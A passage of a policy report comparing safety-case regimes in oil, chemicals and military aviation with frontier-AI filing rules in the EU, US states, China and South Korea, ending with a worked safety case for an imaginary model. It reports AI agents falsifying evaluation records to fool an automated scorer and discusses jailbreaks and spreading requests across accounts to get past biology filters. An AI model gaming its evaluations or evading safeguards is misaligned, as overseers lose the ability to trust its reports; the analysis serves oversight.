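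OSHA's standard doesn't require employers to file their hazard assessments. The employer assembles a team, including someone with experience of the process, to work out what could go wrong and whether the safeguards are enough. The company must keep the team's process hazard analysis for as long as the process runs and update it every five years. An OSHA inspector may read it, usually during a visit made for another reason. A refinery can be subject to both OSHA's and EPA's rules, as the one at Texas City was when it exploded. EPA describes its most demanding prevention programme as "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's standard, so a refinery can do much of the work for both at once.

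| Regime | What the company must produce | When | Does the plant wait for the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore | Safety case | Six months before a production platform operates | Yes, for acceptance |
| UK onshore (COMAH, upper tier) | Safety report | Before construction and before operation | Yes, for conclusions |
| US EPA | Risk management plan | By the time the dangerous quantity is present | No |
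| US OSHA | Process hazard analysis, kept on site | Before the process starts, for a new plant | No |

### Accident figures before and after

No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since operators began to write safety cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work. Suppose such disasters happened about once every 25 years before the reform, which is roughly how long companies had been drilling in British waters when Piper Alpha exploded in 1988. If they struck at random and the reform changed nothing, the chance of none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would be e^(−33/25), or about 27 per cent. The true rate before the reform is also very uncertain, since the estimate rests on one disaster.

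Smaller accidents happen often enough to count, but there are no comparable figures from before the reform, because HSE set up its full database of oil and gas leaks only in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation. The later figures also rise and fall while the law stays the same. HSE provisionally counted 85 major or significant leaks in 2009–10, up from 61 the year before. Deaths are no better as a measure, because many of them, including 16 in April 2009, come from helicopter crashes, and flight safety lies largely outside the platform's safety case.

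Even a clear fall in offshore accidents would be hard to attribute to safety cases. A new regulator arrived at about the same time, the law made operators fit emergency valves to their pipelines, and the recent deaths of 167 people on Piper Alpha may have made the whole industry more careful. Platforms have also aged since then, and output has fallen. Every British operator came under the new system, so there was no group without safety cases for comparison.

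The EPA programme has better figures, but they are even more disputed. Facilities reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. The number of registered facilities also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, but this explains little of the decline, because the accident rate fell by roughly 40 per cent, from about 11.9 to 7.0 per thousand facilities.

EPA concluded in February 2026 that many plants "already had successful prevention programs in place" and proposed to withdraw much of a stricter 2024 rule, most of which had not yet taken effect. It expected this to save industry at least $234 million a year. Jeff Ruch of the environmental group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility replied that the agency had no data showing that company programmes caused the decline. He also pointed out that the previous administration had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same figures, according to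 Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*.

Ruch is right about the cause. All the plants in the figures were already in the programme, so we cannot tell from the decline what would have happened without it. The total also does not measure how serious the accidents were. According to Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), a submission by a group of former EPA staff, 335 accidents between 2014 and 2023, about 27 per cent of those reported, harmed or disrupted the area outside the plant. Campaigners had earlier accused the agency of undercounting accidents and overstating the fall, as EPA (2020) acknowledged in its reply.

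Accidents at chemical plants can be too rare to show whether a safety rule works. New Jersey requires chemical plants to consider safer technologies, such as using a less toxic substance or keeping a smaller stock. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates there were no lower than the national rate, and it dropped a similar national requirement. It later decided that the relevant New Jersey industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. EPA reinstated the national requirement in 2024 based on expert opinion and case studies, but in 2026 it proposed removing it for existing plants because no data showed that it worked.

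Researchers have found little evidence on whether safety cases work. Assurance cases use the same kind of argument as safety cases but can cover any important property of a system. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a NASA study, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits but found little direct evidence that the method makes systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field and want the method to succeed, reached a similar view in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021).

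A proper experiment would be difficult because researchers would have to require safety cases for some platforms and exempt others, then wait decades for enough disasters to compare. They could more easily plant errors in a design and test whether engineers who write a safety case find more of them than engineers who use a checklist. That would test whether writing the argument helps people notice hazards, but not how companies behave when a start-up date depends on the conclusion.

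For now, the case for these regimes rests mainly on reasoning and professional experience. It seems reasonable that a company forced to explain its hazards to a critical reader will find some it would otherwise have missed. But a regulator that copies the method for AI should not claim that accident statistics have proved that it works.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could reach Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board.

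The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air in a bay beside the wing. The danger had built up over decades. The original design put part of the duct in the bay, engineers connected another hot-air system to it in 1979, and in 1989 they made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature. Nobody had properly considered the combined effect of these changes.

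The Nimrod had a safety case that should have revealed its design flaws. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought the exercise had been the best opportunity to find the flaws before they killed anyone.

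People at all three organisations assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished. The ministry's team left much of its job to a relatively junior member of staff without enough supervision, and closed the remaining hazards on inadequate grounds. QinetiQ gave its approval without reading the reports properly. The hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft was in the safety case, but had been wrongly rated as improbable.

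Haddon-Cave believed the problem went beyond one aircraft. Safety cases in military aviation had become long, obscure documents, compiled by outside contractors with little help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. The contractors tried to confirm that a system was safe when they should have been looking for ways it was unsafe. He wrote that this had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

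AI safety cases could fail in the same ways as the Nimrod's. A frontier developer can afford to produce a thousand-page document, and a tired official may find its length reassuring. The developer may also reason as the Nimrod's engineers did and treat a year of uneventful use as proof that the next model will be safe. Work on the Nimrod safety case also started late, as Feakins and colleagues say it does at AI developers, and by then any serious finding would have been expensive and embarrassing.

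Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger, and to make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. By "home-grown" he meant that the organisation using the aircraft should write the case itself, with help from people who worked on the aircraft every day. He also wanted named individuals to be accountable for airworthiness, and a regulator independent of those who bought and operated the aircraft. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

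His last proposal addresses the main difference between the Nimrod and a North Sea platform. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and judged whether it was good enough, so no outside authority could reject it. The failure is therefore a strong warning about companies that assess themselves, including AI developers whose own managers review a model before its release, but a weaker argument against filing with an independent regulator. Independence alone would not have been enough, because QinetiQ was supposed to be independent and still approved reports it had not properly read.

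### Conditions that AI lacks, and one that it has

Offshore and chemical regulators work with hazards whose physics is well understood. Methane burns in air only when it makes up between about 5 and 15 per cent of the mixture. An engineer can use that to decide where to put gas detectors and to calculate how thick a wall must be to withstand an explosion, and an inspector can repeat the calculation. Nobody can calculate from Heron's size and training data whether it will help someone grow a virus, so the developer has to test the model and the inspector has to judge whether the tests were good enough. Understanding the physics gives a critical reader facts to check the safety case against, but it does not guarantee that the case will be good. The Nimrod's safety case was poor even though its engineers understood what happens when fuel touches hot metal.

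Older industries also have mature standards. American chemical plants must follow what EPA calls "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and engineers have been writing codes for boilers and pressure vessels for over a century. An operator can cite the code for an ordinary tank and focus its argument on what is unusual about the plant. AI developers have some templates from the UK AI Security Institute, but no settled standard for how hard a red team must try or how well a filter must perform. Heron's developer would have to defend almost every choice without a standard to cite, which would make the safety case longer and harder to judge.

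Experienced inspectors are scarce in AI too. An inspector who has read the safety cases for forty platforms can often tell what is missing from the next one. Few people outside the AI companies understand frontier models well, and they have no collection of accepted cases to learn from. The UK AI Security Institute is building some of this expertise, though it isn't a regulator. The shortage is another reason for the interim period that Buhl and colleagues suggest, in which companies would file safety cases without needing the regulator to accept them. HSE had an easier start offshore because it had already spent years reading safety reports from chemical sites.

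Frontier AI has few sites, if a site means a developer. EPA cannot closely examine plans from more than 11,000 facilities, but British offshore inspectors deal with only a few hundred installations, and an AI regulator would deal with a handful of companies. It would have time to read every safety case carefully and question the people who wrote it. Its workload would depend more on how often the companies filed than on how many there were. An oil platform may produce for thirty years, so a six-month wait is a small part of its working life. Heron's developer might have a replacement ready by the end of the same wait.

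## What frontier developers must already submit by law

Frontier developers already have to write safety documents in several countries, but few of those documents go to a public authority before a model is deployed. In the European Union, most of the leading developers have agreed to file a report that contains nearly everything a safety case would, but they don't have to wait for a reply before deploying. China makes developers wait, mainly so that it can check that a chatbot will not produce forbidden content. California and New York make companies publish information about their models, and South Korea asks for the results of a risk assessment. Britain has required safety cases for oil platforms for over thirty years but does not ask AI developers for anything comparable.

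### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, these duties bind every frontier company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU. The European AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission, can grant a waiver. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU rules can cover models that California's do not.

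Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It does not specify what the developer must write down. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail. Companies may sign the Code to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security.

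A signatory must give the AI Office two documents. One is a safety framework for the whole company, in which the developer divides each risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, Heron's developer might put models that can explain a textbook in one tier and models that can guide an amateur through laboratory work in the next. It would set out the safeguards for each tier, justify them, and estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

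The other document is the Model Report, which normally covers a single model. To prepare it, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for others.

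The report first describes how the developer built the model, what the model can do, how it differs from earlier models, and how the developer expects people to use it. The report also lists the versions the developer will sell and the principles the model should follow, including topics on which it should refuse instructions. It includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins.

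The developer must then give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has left. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that testers failed to bring out its best performance, or that someone will get round the safeguards. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For Heron, one condition might be a new tool that lets the model order genetic material. The report then explains how the company decided to go ahead and whether any outsiders influenced the decision.

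Most of the remaining pages contain evidence. The developer provides its estimate of each risk and all the evaluation results that help to explain it. It also describes how it ran and scored the tests and, where possible, how people performed on the same tasks. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The American EPA requires a similar pair of scenarios from chemical plants.

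The AI Office also receives at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that it can interpret the results for itself. A sample of five could easily miss falsified transcripts. If roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts in an evaluation of Heron were falsified, the rate Wijk and colleagues found in the July attack, the chance that five random transcripts would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30 per cent. With fifty transcripts it would be 97 per cent. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and should probably do so routinely.

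The developer then describes its safeguards and their limitations, and names the kinds of attacker its security should keep out. It outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or explains why it did not need an outside evaluator. It also reports anything about the model that could change the risks more widely, such as a training method that makes it easier to use computers spread across many sites.

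All four parts of a safety case are present. The description of the model and its expected use supplies the scope, the tiers supply the objective, the evaluations supply the evidence, and the reasons for going ahead supply the argument. The main weakness is the objective, because each developer writes its own definition of acceptable risk. The developer has to justify that definition, as Buhl and colleagues think a safety case should, but two companies could justify very different limits. The "acceptance determination" in the Code is also the developer's own decision, and the AI Office does not have to agree with it before the model goes on sale.

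### Late reports, companies that did not sign, and the Commission's powers

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the reasons for going ahead and the wider changes in risk, but it need not contain the evaluation results. The AI Office might therefore have the argument for Heron's safety without the evidence for about three weeks, while customers were already using the model. Even a report delivered on time may arrive on the day of release, which leaves the AI Office no time to read it before the model is available.

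The duty to send a report begins when a model goes on the market, so OpenAI's internal prototype in the July attack would not normally have needed one of its own. But the Code also requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and to describe in the report how they have used the model themselves.

Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, are still bound by the Act and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code. The guidelines add that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. A company that avoids the Code's format may therefore still have to provide the same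 information in response to separate requests.

Signatories were expected to follow the Code from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Euractiv reported in August 2026 that the Commission had issued its first binding requests for information.

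Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A model stays on sale unless the Commission uses its powers.

### California's published reports

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Unlike the EU's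 Code, the law leaves out harmful manipulation. It also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially the same form. Heron's developer could rely on that exclusion if the model only repeated a textbook, but less easily if it corrected an amateur's mistakes in the laboratory.

A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

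The law requires the company to comply with its own framework. If Heron's developer promises to have an outside team test every model and then skips the test, the state can seek a penalty. This approach lets companies improve their methods without waiting for new legislation, but it also gives them a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is difficult to breach. An analysis for the California Assembly confirms that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only had to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

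The document closest to a safety case is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in the system card they would probably publish anyway.

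The developer of Heron could satisfy these requirements by reporting that it tested the model for biological risk, that the result fell below its threshold, and that an outside firm ran some of the tests. Readers would learn the intended use, which is part of the scope, and a summary of the evidence, and they could find the threshold in the framework. But the law doesn't require the developer to argue that the tests were hard enough or that a model below the threshold is safe enough to release.

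Developers also publish the transparency report on a website rather than sending it to an authority. Large developers must, however, send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. This duty fills part of the gap in the EU's rules because it covers models that a company uses but never sells. But a summary sent every three months could have arrived too late for the attack on Hugging Face in July, which lasted less than a week.

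The law requires the office to receive these summaries of internal risk and keep them secure. The office must also review reports of serious incidents, but the law does not require it to review the summaries, and gives it no power to reject one or to stop a company from using a model. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of the company's own framework. It applies only to the large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

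A million-dollar penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company with revenue in the billions. Public embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent, because journalists and competitors can read what the company publishes, and a false statement about catastrophic risk is unlawful unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The quarterly summaries stay confidential, so they are not exposed to this public scrutiny.

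### Where New York differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final changes brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The two laws have the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds, and they require nearly the same transparency report. New York's wording on safety frameworks is slightly stricter, because companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Developers also need the state's agreement to file their internal-risk summaries on their own schedule.

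The biggest difference is a registration requirement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Filing is therefore a condition of deployment, but the statement contains nothing about safety. The full text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the details change materially.

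New York has set up a procedure for filing before deployment and used it to collect ownership details. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, will run it. Companies that fail to register face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A state spokeswoman declined to explain how officials would enforce registration.

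Penalties for other violations are higher than in California. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that on 17 November she announced a unit to enforce AI law. Large developers also pay for the office that oversees them, and the department sets each developer's share. This could help with the shortage of expert inspectors, since the office doesn't have to rely only on the state budget to hire them.

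DIGIT can also write new rules. The Act allows it to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and gives the example of requiring developers to file their safety frameworks with the office. DIGIT might use this power to ask for the reasoning behind a transparency report. It would probably need a new law to make companies wait for its approval before deploying a model, because the power covers reporting and publication and does not mention permission to deploy.

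Illinois will start enforcing a similar law at the beginning of 2027, with independent audits added, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### Reports after an incident

All these regimes also require developers to file reports after something has gone wrong. In California, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, it has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so leaving an investigation unfinished does not extend the deadline. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

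Signatories of the EU's Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

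Whether a developer must report an event like the July attack depends on how the law defines an incident. A cyberattack by a model fits the EU's category of serious breaches, which must be reported within five days. The American states define four kinds of critical incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these from the attack. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified records, but mostly to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that would count. A company could therefore have a serious warning of danger and no clear duty to report it in either state.

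Incident reports are useful evidence for the next safety case, but they can't replace one, because they cover failures only after someone has noticed them. A developer should use a safety case to persuade the authority beforehand that such failures are unlikely.

### China's self-assessment before launch

China comes closest to the process that supporters of AI safety cases want, in which a company assesses its own system, files the assessment and waits. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to systems that a company only develops or uses internally. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The measures set no computing threshold, so a small company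 with a modest model may have to file while a laboratory with a powerful unreleased model does not.

The developer assesses its own service and files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, along with supporting material such as its list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can test the model before the case goes to the national regulator. The company normally launches the service only after registration, so the procedure works much like a licence, even though the Measures describe it as an assessment and a filing.

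The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It developed from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, that set numerical pass marks. Under the 2024 document, a developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of questions from a second bank, made up of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent from a third bank of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. This last test is a good idea that the Western laws lack, since it stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

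The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters. No group is devoted to dangerous scientific ability or loss of control. The pass marks reflect this, since a chatbot that gives 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 could still pass. That rate may be tolerable for biased or offensive remarks, but if the questions were about growing a dangerous virus, even one complete answer could be unacceptable.

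Like a safety case, the Chinese filing has a scope (the service as the public will use it), an objective (the pass marks) and evidence (the test results). But the state supplies the argument, by deciding in advance that a service that meets the pass marks is safe enough. The developer does not have to explain why 1,000 questions are sufficient or what the test might have missed. This makes the filing closer to the certificate of compliance described earlier, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

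The Measures set no fixed fine of their own for most breaches. They rely on the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and otherwise let officials issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service. For a company that depends on Chinese users, suspension may matter more than a fine.

Supporters of filing can fairly cite China as proof that a regulator can review AI systems before launch without halting the industry, since Chinese companies have continued to release competitive models. But checking a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden subjects is much easier than judging whether a model could help with a biological attack, so the Chinese rules are little guide to how long the harder review would take. Critics may also see China as a warning that a government able to withhold permission on safety grounds can use the same power to control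 what people read.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training used more computation than a limit set by decree. The decree sets the limit at 10^26 operations, the same as in California, and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

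The filing goes to a national authority, but the Act does not require the company to wait for approval or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could comply by submitting a list of risks and the measures taken against each one. The minister can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, though the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

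Britain has no equivalent duty, so a company can release a frontier model there without filing a safety case with anyone. The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation and cannot require them to submit anything. Even so, British officials know more about reviewing safety cases than most of their foreign counterparts, and some of the best work on applying safety cases to AI comes from the institute.

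### How the documents compare

| Place and threshold | Main document and recipient | When it is due | Must the developer wait? | Largest penalty | Does it require an argument that the risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatories of the Code (10^25 operations) | Model Report, to the AI Office | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
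| EU, other developers (10^25 operations) | Proof of compliance by other means, to the Commission | No fixed date for a Model Report | No | As above | Partly: they must explain how they comply |
| California (10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue) | Transparency report, to the public; internal-risk summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services | By deployment; every three months by default | No | $1 million per violation | No |
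| New York, from 2027 (as in California) | As in California, with summaries to DIGIT, plus a disclosure statement | As in California; statement before developing, deploying or operating a model | Only until it has filed the statement and paid its share of costs | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No |
| China (public services that could influence opinion) | Security self-assessment, to the Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | Yes, in practice | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws | No: the standard sets pass marks |
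| South Korea (10^26 operations, with further conditions) | Results of risk assessment and reduction, to the science ministry | After the assessment | No | 30 million won for ignoring an order | No |

Developers that have signed the EU's Code would have less new writing to do than they might claim if they had to file a safety case elsewhere. They already have to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and when that explanation would fail, so they could reuse much of the Model Report. The main burden would be finishing the document earlier and waiting while the regulator reads it. Companies outside the Code would have more to write, as would any signatories whose Model Reports contain long lists of test results but little justification. Outsiders cannot easily identify those signatories, because signatories publish at most a summary of the report.

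## What a filed safety case would have to contain

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model sold online as a general assistant, had to file a full safety case. One part would address the danger that Heron helps a novice make a biological weapon. A complete filing would also cover cyberattacks, loss of control and any other hazards the developer found, but this one is enough to show how the parts of a filing depend on one another.

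### Scope

Buhl and colleagues want the scope to describe the system and its intended use in detail, state which later changes the case allows for, and list its assumptions. Heron's developer would begin with the exact version of the weights, but a company can sell one set of weights as two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable is open to the general public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted people and organisations, so a safety case for Fable would provide little evidence that Mythos is safe.

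The safeguards need a version number and a date too, since the developer can change them at any time. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company wanted fewer false alarms, and it still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology. The change may well have been sensible, but a regulator who had accepted a safety case for Fable 5 in July would have been relying on tests of a filter no longer in use.

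The scope also has to cover tools and users. Heron might be able to search the web and run code but not order laboratory supplies. Its users might be anyone with a paid account, plus 200 verified laboratories for which the developer relaxes the filter. Anthropic runs a verification programme for biologists whose work its safeguards obstruct, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic also reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Heron's developer did the same with biology questions, the scope would have to include the older model too.

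A regulator should read the assumptions in a safety case with suspicion. Buhl and colleagues give the example of assuming that a safeguard resists jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. If Heron's case assumed this, it would assume most of what it was supposed to prove. Assumptions are better suited to things the developer doesn't control, such as whether companies selling synthetic DNA will keep screening their orders.

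Buhl and colleagues warn that frontier models have too many uses for anyone to assess every scenario individually, and that developers may have to write cases for narrower applications. Heron's developer could file one case for the public product and another for the laboratories. That would mean more writing, but a doubt about the laboratories' looser filter would not delay the public product.

### Finding the hazards and keeping a log

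A developer has to know how much harm counts before it can list the hazards. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars. A case written to that standard could leave out an attack that killed eighty people, which would count as catastrophic under California's law. Feakins and colleagues find it unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify, and think any plan for a regulator to evaluate safety cases has to settle who decides.

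For the biological hazard, the developer could draw up a grid listing the kinds of people who might want help (a novice, a trained scientist or an organised group), the stages of the work at which they might need it, and the ways they could reach the model, such as an ordinary account or a stolen laboratory login. Three kinds of people, five stages and four ways in make 60 combinations. For each one, the developer must either record a hazardous event or explain why it isn't credible. Chemical engineers do something similar when they go through a plant's drawing pipe by pipe and ask what would happen with too much flow, too little or none.

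The grid makes the developer consider more than the kind of culprit it already has in mind. A list that covered only novices, for example, would have left out the scientists Anthropic blocked for using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

Nobody can prove that a list of routes to an attack is complete, but the developer can estimate how many are missing by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 routes and the other finds 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If its 15 routes are also 60 per cent of all the routes, there are about 25 in total, and since the teams have found 23 between them, about two are missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams have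 the same blind spots, which is likely if they work for the same company, so one team should come from outside.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes completeness an explicit claim, including "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight claims in its argument about misaligned models. Heron's developer should do the same, because critics can dispute a claim more easily than an omission.

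The developer keeps the results in a hazard log, which engineers use to track the hazards they still have to deal with and the people responsible. One entry for Heron might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Heron can solve problems in virology laboratory work |
| Hazardous event | A novice gets past a step at which he would otherwise have failed |
| Causes | Virology papers in the training text; jailbreaks; questions spread over several accounts |
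| Measures taken | Some papers removed before training; training to refuse; filter; account monitoring |
| Residual risk | Low for single conversations, unknown for spread-out questions |
| Status | Open until the red team has tested spread-out questions |
| Owner | The head of biological safety, by name |
| Reopen if | Heron gains a new tool, or anyone reports a jailbreak that works |

Before reading any argument, a regulator can count the log's open entries and see who closed the others and on what grounds. That count would have exposed the Nimrod safety case at once. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are already well placed to keep such logs, because they publish test results, articles on safety concerns and system cards. This seems generous, because a published test result has no owner or status, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone has dealt with the problem it revealed.

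### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

In an inability argument, the developer claims that Heron could not give a novice significant help even if it tried. The developer has to define significant help, show that its tests would detect it, and show that the testers drew out the model's best performance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a usable definition, under which a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better ways of prompting it may be found later.

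This type of argument weakens as models improve, because it depends on the model failing at something. If a model can't explain why a cell culture died, its developer has an easy case. Once a later model can explain this, the developer must find another step at which the model still fails, and show that a novice could not get past that step in some other way. Heron beat practising virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions, so its developer has few such steps left.

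According to a summary of the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested the model with expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, tests of whether it could evade DNA screening, and trials of how much it helped people acquire biological weapons. Anthropic still could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require stronger safeguards under its policy, so it released the model with those safeguards. It had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, but a developer that can't rule out the danger needs a safety argument that doesn't depend on the model being incapable of harm.

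The developer can argue instead that safeguards will stop Heron from giving the help. It must then show that every route to the model passes through the safeguards, that they withstand determined attackers, and that staff act on warnings in time. It can also estimate which safeguard matters most. Suppose a novice needs five forbidden answers, the filter stops 97 per cent of attempts, and the developer closes an account at its third blocked request. If attempts succeed or fail independently, each account yields about 0.09 answers on average before it closes, so the novice would need roughly 54 accounts. The argument therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open 54 accounts, which the filter does not affect. It also depends on the novice not finding a jailbreak that works every time, because with such a jailbreak one account would be enough.

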